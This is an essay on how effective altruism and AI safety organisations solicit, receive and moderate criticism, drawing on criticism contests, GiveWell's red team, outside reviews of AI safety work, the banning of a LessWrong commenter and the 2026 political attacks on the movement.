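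Devil's advocates are still better than nothing. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which combined earlier experiments and found that people made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate. But they warn that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense. In their own analysis, working teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform slightly worse, with a correlation of about −0.2. This may be partly because failing teams have more to argue about.

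The people in these experiments had little to lose by disagreeing. In an AI safety organisation, a dissenter may need a reference from the person whose plan they are criticising. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whom to invite than about how to get honest criticism from someone who is afraid. An organisation should find someone who already doubts the plan and introduce them as a person who disagrees, not as a devil's advocate.

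If a community can't find someone who really disagrees with a decision, a member can spend several days writing a detailed case against it and then answer questions about that case. Nemeth recommended this as the closest substitute for a real dissenter in the Behavioral Scientist article *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

### The 2022 criticism contest

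Effective altruism has tried paying for criticism. In June 2022, organisers on the EA Forum set aside $100,000 for the best critiques of the movement and its work (*Announcing a contest*). They received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two entries on how the charity evaluator GiveWell calculates cost-effectiveness. Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and Lukas Gloor received the same amount for a new approach to population ethics. One of the $5,000 prizes went to Haydn Belfield, who warned that well-meaning AI researchers might wrongly convince themselves that they were in an arms race.

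A judge who read 170 entries wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. Many academics were criticising a version of EA that was years out of date. The judge thought the repetition might mean that EA ignored its critics, that critics didn't read one another, or that there are only so many criticisms to make. The organisers planned an "EA Bug Tracker" to keep track of valid criticisms.

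The entry that now looks most important did not win a prize. Its pseudonymous author argued that EA's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried gave it reasons to adopt views that suited him, and that the movement was ignoring the conflict of interest. The organisers announced the winners about a month before FTX collapsed. The entry didn't predict fraud, and the judges may have had good reasons to prefer others. But the contest offered no response other than a prize, so none of the organisations taking FTX's money had to answer the criticism.

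It is hard to find a decision that changed because of the contest. The best candidate is an entry by three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, who argued that GiveWell overestimated the long-term benefits of deworming. GiveWell expected to cut its estimate by 10–30%. But the researchers had published the critique in July, and GiveWell would probably have responded to it without the contest. On a much smaller scale, Elizabeth Van Nostrand's entry on vegan nutrition led to blood tests for a handful of people.

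### GiveWell's narrower questions

GiveWell ran its own contest that autumn and asked for criticism of particular cost-effectiveness estimates. Entrants had to propose a change that could materially change the result, and all 49 did. A researcher divided their entries into 100 suggestions and recorded whether GiveWell would work on each one.

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present shared first place for a critique of GiveWell's figures on water chlorination. GiveWell expected the critique to change its estimate for one programme by 5–10%. It thought the entries might move money between programmes but probably wouldn't add or remove any recommended charity. Some entrants proposed things GiveWell was already doing, because its spreadsheets were hard to follow.

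The other winner, Noah Haber, argued that GiveWell was likely to overfund programmes with uncertain benefits. If several programmes are equally good but the evidence for some is poor, the highest estimate will often be an overestimate. Haber wanted GiveWell to model the uncertainty fully and use the results to choose programmes. A year later GiveWell promised to publish more analysis of uncertainty, but in 2024 an anonymous forum user pointed out in *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty...* that the promised figures had not appeared. By the user's count, GiveWell made $120 million in grants in the first half of that year.

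A GiveWell researcher replied that the user was right and promised to add a range to each main estimate. The researcher also explained that GiveWell had rejected Haber's larger proposal because it preferred to be sceptical about each number going into a calculation instead of adjusting the final result. Haber may still be right. Readers learned about the delay only because somebody checked, but they can see what GiveWell decided and why.

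The strongest evidence that criticism can change decisions comes from a red team that GiveWell formed from its own staff in 2023. The team examined four top charities and found four mistakes and ten subjects that needed more work. GiveWell estimates in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) that this led it to make about $37 million in grants it would not otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million in grants that it otherwise would have. Together these equal about a sixth of the roughly $340 million in grants it considered. Most of the change came from the simple correction of checking death rates against several sources instead of trusting one.

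| | EA contest, 2022 | GiveWell contest, 2022 | GiveWell red team, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | Anyone | Anyone | GiveWell staff |
| Subject | Anything about EA | Specific cost-effectiveness estimates | Four charities |
| Prizes | $120,000 | $119,500, including $20,000 for the deworming critique | None |
| Who had to respond | Nobody | GiveWell's researchers | GiveWell's researchers |
| Known effect | Hard to trace | Revised estimates and some changes in method | About $57 million in changed grants |

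GiveWell made these estimates of its own success. A staff red team can find a bad number more easily than it can question whether GiveWell should exist. One of the four mistakes the red team found was that GiveWell talked too little to outside experts. Staff then spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. GiveWell also rated its progress on each of the 14 problems from 0 to 10 and gave itself scores as low as 4, which makes the report more believable.

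GiveWell doesn't have time to red-team every grant thoroughly. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) describes GiveWell's attempt to use AI for some of the work. An outsider criticised its method in *GiveWell's AI red teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, and GiveWell replied that it had since built a better system with several AI agents. AI can check a spreadsheet with little effort, but it can't report what a charity's former employees are afraid to say unless someone finds them and asks.

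### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

Correcting a death rate rarely threatens anyone's career, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp attacked the assumptions of a whole field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that existing ways of studying existential risks (those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) were not fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They particularly criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which judges a catastrophe largely by whether it would prevent a vast, technologically advanced future. They wanted the field to include more values and make its decisions more democratically.

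In the forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining thing they had written. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. The two co-authors chose about half the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Many reviewers were fair and helpful. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that the paper would offend funders. Cremer wrote that the pair lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute. Other people thanked them privately but didn't want to be publicly linked to the paper.

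Several funders responded publicly within days. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help fund detailed criticism of EA. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors about funders had not spoken for the organisation. Cremer had already said that she didn't know whether the fears were justified. Quite possibly, the funders were sincere and researchers who depended on them were frightened anyway.

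Other commenters thought the paper deserved much of its hostile reception. One complained that it tried to cover too much, often asserted its case without arguing for it, and ignored standard replies. For example, it discussed democracy without explaining how a vote could represent future generations. The commenter also asked what trying to prevent publication had actually involved, and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw money. An independent person with access to the emails could have answered these reasonable questions. But weak arguments only justify rejecting a paper or writing a rebuttal, not warning its authors about their funding.

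### Why ten critics stayed anonymous

In January 2023 about ten members of the effective altruism (EA) movement published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They argued that EA welcomes "shallow" criticism and resists "deep" criticism. Shallow criticism, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher, is phrased in the movement's own vocabulary. Deep criticism includes challenges to basic assumptions, prominent people or the distribution of power, and it often sounds like the work of an outsider.

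The authors stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, their access to EA events and their chances of another grant. Most either lived on insecure grants or were using up savings while they looked for funding. They accepted that funders were sincere about welcoming criticism, but they had seen few strongly critical projects get money. They also said they had heard grantmakers dismiss research because its authors didn't share EA's values. Because there were so few funders and they all knew each other, the authors thought one bad impression could spread.

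This fear can silence people even when it is exaggerated. The 2022 contest paid an average of about $350 per entry. A researcher who lives on $80,000 a year in grants and sees a 1% chance that publishing a critique will cost them a year's income faces an expected loss of $800. Critics have motives other than money, but the people with the most to lose often know the most about the organisation.

The anonymous authors had trouble proving their case. When a critic asked for examples of suppressed work, they replied that there would be few, since people who are afraid don't publish. That may be true, but a community with no suppression would also have few examples. A funder could help settle the matter by listing its grants to its public critics. An outside researcher could also survey people who have left the field about what they decided not to publish.

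Anonymity has drawbacks for readers too. They can't tell whether ten authors reached similar conclusions separately or spent years in the same office, or whether one of them has a grudge against a rival. A trusted intermediary could confirm where an anonymous critic worked and what they had a chance to see, without revealing the critic's name.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the same document, also proposes remedies. It recommends that organisations pay red teams that include former members, give reasons when they reject criticism, and set up a clear route from a red team's findings to a decision. It also recommends that organisations that commission research announce in advance how they would respond to different results. These are practical steps that an organisation can take without accepting the authors' view of EA.

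### Easy to praise, hard to act on

The contest results only partly fit the charge that EA resists deep criticism. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for an essay describing "EA judo", in which members answer a valid criticism by saying the critic has just shown how to do EA better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz won $1,000 for *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, even though many of the judges disagreed with him. The essay welcomed the prize money but attacked the contest and listed 21 assumptions that he thought the movement left unexamined. But an organisation can give a critic a prize without changing anything, so these awards are weak evidence that EA acts on deep criticism.

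Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that sweeping criticism is easier to hear than specific criticism. Psychiatrists at a conference happily applaud a speaker who says that their profession has lost its way, he wrote, but they are much less pleased to hear that a particular treatment doesn't work. The GiveWell figures support him. *Doing EA Better* would class the correction to GiveWell's data on death rates as shallow, yet that correction redirected tens of millions of dollars.

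One of the contest's judges suspected that the more an entry questioned EA's foundations, the less clear its recommendations were, perhaps because few people have time to work on both. The judge who read 170 entries offered another explanation, that fundamental criticism changes people over about three years without leaving a trace of what caused the change. That may well be true, but any organisation that ignores its critics could claim the same. The explanation would be easier to believe if members kept dated records of their views.

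*Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* shows why such records would help. Open Philanthropy asked for the best challenges to its views on AI. When a reader asked how much less worried about AI the organization now was, a staff member answered that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much. Either unconvincing entries or stubborn judges could explain this. Outsiders could have better assessed which it was if the judges had published their probabilities from before and after reading the entries, with reasons.

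Some proposals for deep change also face serious objections. Cremer and *Doing EA Better* both called for much larger groups to decide how EA money is spent, and the latter suggested making all EA funding decisions collectively within five years. A reply listed by the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) is titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". A donor who dislikes being outvoted can stop giving. That is a good reason not to force collective decisions on donors, but it doesn't rule out the proposed small experiments, with a limited sum from a donor who agrees to them.

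### Outside reviews in AI safety

Some AI companies now ask outsiders to review their safety work. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside experts, including METR, to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test and added a test whose answers the model could not have seen in training. The review changed the evidence OpenAI had, but it isn't known to have changed the decision to release the models. It had to happen before the release because a company can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

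METR also reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic had released the models months earlier, so the review could improve the next assessment but couldn't affect that release. The same was true when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models that summer. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults, which makes them useful critics but also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

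In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. The Forecasting Research Institute reported one in 2024 with 22 participants. One group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither had moved much. They also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Such a project can clarify a disagreement, but it is unlikely to produce a consensus for a funder who has to decide next month.

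### A worked example

Suppose a foundation is considering a $6 million grant for a fellowship that will train 100 AI safety researchers over three years. The programme officer expects 60 of them to get jobs in the field and thinks 20 of those 60 would have done so without the fellowship. By that estimate, the grant would produce 40 extra researchers at $150,000 each. Eight weeks before the vote, the board writes down that it will pay up to $300,000 for each extra researcher.

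The board, not the programme officer, then hires a critic, a labour economist who has publicly doubted that fellowships change careers and has never asked the foundation for money. She gets $20,000 whatever she concludes, and her contract lets her publish. The foundation gives her the budget and past application records with the names removed. A lawyer outside the foundation collects comments from former fellows who don't want to be identified, and checks that they attended.

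Her report is due three weeks before the vote. The programme officer and the fellowship have a week to correct factual errors but can't alter her conclusions. She reports that 45% of applicants who narrowly missed a place last time got AI safety jobs anyway. If so, the grant would produce only 15 extra researchers, at $400,000 each, which is above the board's limit. The board has to answer this and her other findings in writing before it votes.

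| What the critic found | The board's answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only 15 of the 60 jobs would be due to the fellowship | Partly accepted. The narrowly rejected applicants had more work experience than the fellows. Allowing for that, the board estimates 25 extra researchers at $240,000 each | The board approves one year's money, $2 million, and the fellowship must track rejected applicants |
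| Two former fellows say that a mentor controlled both their housing and their references | Accepted | The fellowship must separate the two roles before it receives any money |
| The field needs policy specialists more than technical researchers | Not settled. The question affects every grant, so the board can't resolve it here | The board puts it on the agenda of its strategy meeting in March and names a director to reply publicly by April |

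The board publishes her report and its response on the same day, leaving out details that would identify the former fellows. She can add a page explaining where she thinks the response is wrong. After a year, someone other than the programme officer checks whether the fellowship has made the changes and recalculates the cost. If the cost is above $300,000, the foundation keeps the remaining $4 million unless the board publicly explains why it has raised its limit.

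## Telling bad faith from unwelcome criticism

The economist in that example was easy to trust because the board had chosen her. Most critics are uninvited, and a few want to damage the group. Someone who argues in bad faith hides their real aim, so members naturally ask what a critic wants.

### Why motive is a poor test

Nobody can observe a motive directly, and people are bad at guessing their opponents' motives. The psychologists Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked Democrats and Republicans, and Israelis and Palestinians, why each side took part in their conflict. People tended to say that their own side acted out of love for its members and the other side out of hatred. The bias shrank when the researchers paid American participants for accurate answers, an incentive that a moderator judging an attack on a friend doesn't have.

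Even a correct guess about a critic's motives may reveal little about whether the criticism is right. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two months before his equity vested, and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI long before joining the industry and that effective altruists had helped him stage the announcement. But Goertzel also thought the fear was sincere. Someone can sincerely believe a warning and plan its publicity with friends, whether or not the warning is correct.

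Hostile critics can be right. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls EA "a dangerous cult" and doesn't try to sound balanced, but also warns that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring EA billions of dollars. Whatever readers think of Torres, they can check how much money arrives and whether the recipients keep criticising Anthropic.

### Judging conduct instead

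A moderator can judge what someone did and leave the argument for others to assess.

| Conduct | What the moderator can check | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | The original words | Ask for a correction, or add one |
| Repeating a false claim after a correction | The correction, and evidence that the person saw it | Label the claim, then restrict the person if they continue |
| Harassment | Messages, including any sent after a request to stop | Block contact, and suspend or ban if necessary |
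| Publishing private information | The post itself | Remove the information immediately |

These rules should apply equally to the group's defenders. The rule on false claims should cover only factual claims that someone can check. Otherwise a moderator could "correct" a critic's opinion that a grant was wasteful and then punish the critic for repeating it.

When moderators remove harmful material from a post, they should keep the criticism. For example, if a complaint about wasted money includes a staff member's home address, the moderator can delete the address and leave the complaint.

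This approach has trouble when one person breaks no rule but still uses up everyone's time, or when many people coordinate a campaign in which each message is acceptable on its own.

### How the forums moderate

LessWrong's moderators deal with most problems by asking someone in a comment to change their behaviour. They can also limit how often a person comments, or ban them from the site. Since 2018, authors with enough karma (points from other users' votes) have been able to ban particular people from commenting on their own posts.

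The EA Forum's moderators usually warn people first, then ban repeat offenders for a fixed period and explain why in a public comment. A banned user can appeal.

LessWrong has no comparable way to appeal a decision by its head moderator, Oliver Habryka, who also runs Lightcone. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) explains why he decided against an independent panel. He thinks good judges would be expensive and that panel members tend to make little effort because they have no stake in the result. He would rather take personal responsibility and be available to argue. People who disagree can complain, leave, or try to persuade Eliezer Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

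### The ban of Said Achmiz

In August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz, one of LessWrong's best-known critics, for three years. Achmiz often asked authors for definitions and examples, and told them bluntly when their answers didn't satisfy him. He had also built a website for reading Yudkowsky's essays and helped maintain GreaterWrong, another way of reading the forum. Habryka says this work made the moderators much slower to ban him.

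Habryka's main complaint was about effort, since he guessed that a critical comment takes about five times as long to answer properly as to write. He also thought Achmiz's questions implied that authors had done something wrong, though Achmiz denied passing judgement when asked. He believed authors couldn't ignore the questions because readers would take silence for ignorance. He suspected that a few of Achmiz's most active supporters cast most of the votes deep in long threads, which gave authors a false idea of what the forum thought of them.

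The moderators had tried milder measures since about 2017. In 2023, after a long conflict between Achmiz and another prominent user, Duncan Sabien, *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* announced that both were suspended until they agreed terms with the moderators. The moderators then limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka says Achmiz's behaviour improved for a few months, but that he then resumed calling for authors to face criticism if they banned him from their posts.

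Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz and a frequent LessWrong author, published the most detailed objection, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), nine months later. Davis argues that a forum can't force people to improve their arguments unless commenters point out mistakes, including ones the author considers minor. Authors who disliked Achmiz could already keep him off their posts, and eight had done so. Davis also says Habryka misrepresented Achmiz's view on replying to comments. Achmiz had written in 2020 that an author who ignores a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant", but in 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought was bad.

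Davis also checked some of the complaints. Habryka had listed Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich among the authors Achmiz discouraged. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had become positive. Habryka answered that he had discussed Achmiz with both men years earlier, and Alexander later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Another author, Benjamin Hoffman, denied in *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* that Achmiz was a major reason he had left. Habryka replied that the conflict had seemed to him part of the reason.

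Other complaints are stronger. Sabien said he had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth Van Nostrand thought the site would be better without him. A former reader wrote under the announcement that fear of Achmiz was about an eighth of their reason for drifting away. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any authors' complaints, because he had seen enough of the comments himself.

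Commenters under Habryka's announcement of the ban disagreed about how it would affect criticism. One predicted that discouraging quick criticism would reduce criticism rather than improve it, since critics already get little reward. Habryka replied that he and other critics comment more when they don't expect such threads. One user quit the site in protest. LessWrong could test both predictions by comparing how many critical comments were posted, and how many people wrote them, before and after the ban.

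### When someone breaks no rule

Habryka's argument about effort is the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't depend on what Achmiz wanted. If each comment takes six minutes to write, twenty comments under one post take the critic two hours. At Habryka's ratio, answering them takes the author ten hours. A limit of three comments cuts the author's time to an hour and a half, and readers still see the critic's best objections.

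The 2023 limit expired after three months. A longer one would have been a reasonable next step, especially since the moderators had described Achmiz as law-abiding when given specific rules. A longer limit would not have stopped him from criticising authors elsewhere on the site for banning him, but Davis thinks he was entitled to do that. The moderators' time matters too, and Habryka says he had spent about 100 hours on Achmiz almost every year.

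The case is weaker where Habryka relies on implied meaning. He writes that moderators must sometimes police the "vibe" of comments without fully explaining how the words create it. Outsiders can't check such a judgement, and critics can't easily comply with it. He also argues that misconduct that is harder to catch should be punished more harshly, because otherwise people would gain from it on average. If covert hostility is worth 10 points to someone and moderators catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 100 points to deter them.

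A commenter objected that Habryka's calculation left out innocent people who would be penalized. Suppose five of 100 commenters are covertly hostile, and moderators catch one of them but wrongly flag 2% of the other 95. About two of the three people who receive the harsh penalty would then have done nothing wrong. Habryka agreed that he had omitted this.

He had good rules for his own conduct. He promised to wait several days before banning any established user, encouraged colleagues to publish their disagreements, and gave Achmiz a place to reply for two weeks. But he had been arguing with Achmiz for years, and once posted roughly 40 comments in a single dispute with him at New Year. Somebody who hadn't taken part in those arguments should have made the decision, or at least heard an appeal.

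### When every message is acceptable

If 200 new accounts ask an AI safety group the same polite question about its funding in one weekend, spending five minutes on each reply would take almost 17 hours. The group can instead publish one good answer, merge the duplicate threads, and make all new accounts wait before they can vote. This answers the question without requiring moderators to decide who is sincere.

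van der Linden and Jagolinzer (2026), in *Beware of anti-woke campaigners’ attack playbook*, recommend watching for typical moves such as cherry-picking evidence, singling out minorities and coordinating harassment. They study disinformation and have themselves faced antisemitic slurs and accusations of leading a cult. Harassment is a good sign of a hostile campaign. Cherry-picking is a poor one, since sincere people do it all the time.

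Coordination isn't bad faith either, unless people conceal it. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) presents the letter as part of a premeditated EA campaign. Much of its evidence is the past jobs, donations and funders of people at Guidelight and Encode, two nonprofits that supported the letter. But the letter seems to have acknowledged their support.

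Ties to EA are common in a small field. If 80% of comparable organisers have one, all three organisers will have one about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), even without coordination. Private instructions, or a plan written before the events that supposedly prompted the letter, would be better evidence of a secret campaign. Organisers should still disclose their ties, which are relevant to readers judging the letter.

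### The 2026 attacks on effective altruism

In mid-September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking EA by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called the ideology behind EA and AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, described EA-linked organisations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" seeking tougher regulation. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

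The writer of a memo circulating in the White House went further, accusing EA of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and describing the personal links between EA and Anthropic's leaders as "the Anthropic knot". News agency AFP called it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work at the White House. EA's defenders want their critics to be accurate, so they should also attribute the memo correctly.

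The memo mixes facts with caricature. Some effective altruists do worry about shrimp, and Anthropic's president is married to a prominent effective altruist. But EA donors pay for malaria nets too, and GiveWell estimates that the money it has directed will save about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children. The funding ties are also real, as they were when critics accused EA of infiltrating Washington in 2023, but they don't show that warnings about AI are false.

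EA has no official spokesperson, so its members answered separately. In an AFP report that eNCA republished, Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, said that EA's ideas are so strange that people "genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement should explain them better. He saw the attention as a chance to be more open. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, thought having no leader was good for EA even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told." Anthropic's leaders mostly denied belonging to the movement.

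The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch EA, was more combative. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), he contrasted the movement's popularity among people who know its principles with Trump's low approval ratings. That comparison doesn't address the critics' arguments, though he also answered the charge about shrimp by citing the lives the movement's donations are expected to save. Robinson's approach is better because a reader who has honestly misunderstood EA can learn from an explanation but will only resent an insult.

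More substantial criticism came in the same weeks from the blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has friends in the rationalist community and thinks its aims are mostly good. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) argues that the community's members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For example, someone may carefully revise the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 60% without asking whether their way of comparing present and future lives makes sense. Rao thinks this is dangerous in a movement with growing influence over AI, and wants other institutions to limit its power. EA could respond by naming decisions it changed because someone from another discipline or moral tradition rejected its usual framework.

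*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), a critique from the left, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their wealth. This is another claim about motive, but it suggests a useful test: whether organisations funded by these donors ever support policies that would cost the donors money. Williams's objection that EA is too close to the AI industry also deserves an answer, whoever benefits from the publicity.

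### When members start to look disloyal

Outside attacks can make an internal critic look like an enemy. Suppose ten members a month complain that a movement depends too heavily on AI money. Then a political campaign begins, and 90 hostile accounts a month start making the same complaint. An unsigned complaint now has a 90% chance of coming from an opponent. But that figure doesn't apply to a known member who has raised the issue for five years, and the campaign doesn't change whether the complaint is true.

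Members may also keep quiet to avoid helping the other side. Their silence is hard to interpret because they may instead fear losing grants, which is why some EA critics were already staying anonymous in 2023.

There is no clear public case of an EA organisation punishing an internal critic as disloyal during the 2026 attacks. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because a lost invitation or grant rarely becomes public. At least some members criticised the movement openly. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist communication*, Masley (2026) complained about "fake caricatures" of EA but said many criticisms of its ideas, people and organisations were valid and important.

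Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defended EA's record but criticised the wing that thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Olvera suspects that many in that wing privately believe the risk is lower and exaggerate their certainty to make people act. This may be true of some, but it is a guess about fellow members' motives. It would be fairer to ask them to publish their probabilities and reasons, which everyone could then assess.

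### Questions to ask before restricting someone

Suppose Nadia has belonged to an AI safety group's forum for a year. An AI company pays a third of the group's budget, and she argues that the company has too much influence over the research. In the past month she has written 80 comments, 50 of them under the director's posts. She said the company had blocked a critical report. The director showed her that the group had published the report unchanged, but she has since repeated the claim twice. She also posted a screenshot that included a junior employee's phone number. Two members say she secretly works for a lobbying firm and wants to destroy the group.

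| Question | Answer in Nadia's case |
|---|---|
| What did she do that an outsider could check? | She published a phone number and twice repeated a false claim after seeing the correction |
| Has anyone told her exactly what to stop? | Yes, about the false claim. Nobody has mentioned the number of comments |
| What would happen to a loyal member who did the same? | Last year one published somebody's address and got a two-week suspension |
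| Which part of her criticism could be right? | The company does pay a third of the budget, and could influence the research without blocking anything |
| What is the mildest step that would stop the harm? | Removing the number, correcting the claim and limiting comments under each post |
| Who should decide, and who should hear an appeal? | A moderator she hasn't criticised, then a named person outside the group |
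| When will somebody review the decision? | In three months |

The moderator removes the phone number straight away and asks Nadia for her side before deciding anything else. She says she overlooked the number and still distrusts the director, but offers no evidence that the company blocked the report. The moderator suspends her for two weeks, the same penalty the forum gave the loyal member, and adds a correction to her two comments. For the next three months, she may write at most three comments a week under any one post. The moderator publishes the reasons for these decisions without repeating the rumour about the lobbying firm.

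Nadia's argument about the company's influence stays up. The director answers it by listing the projects the company paid for and explaining who chose them. The forum also starts asking everyone who writes about the group's funding, including its defenders, to disclose any relevant employer. If Nadia comes back, sticks to the limit and keeps saying the company has too much influence, the moderator should leave her alone, even if the director is tired of hearing it.
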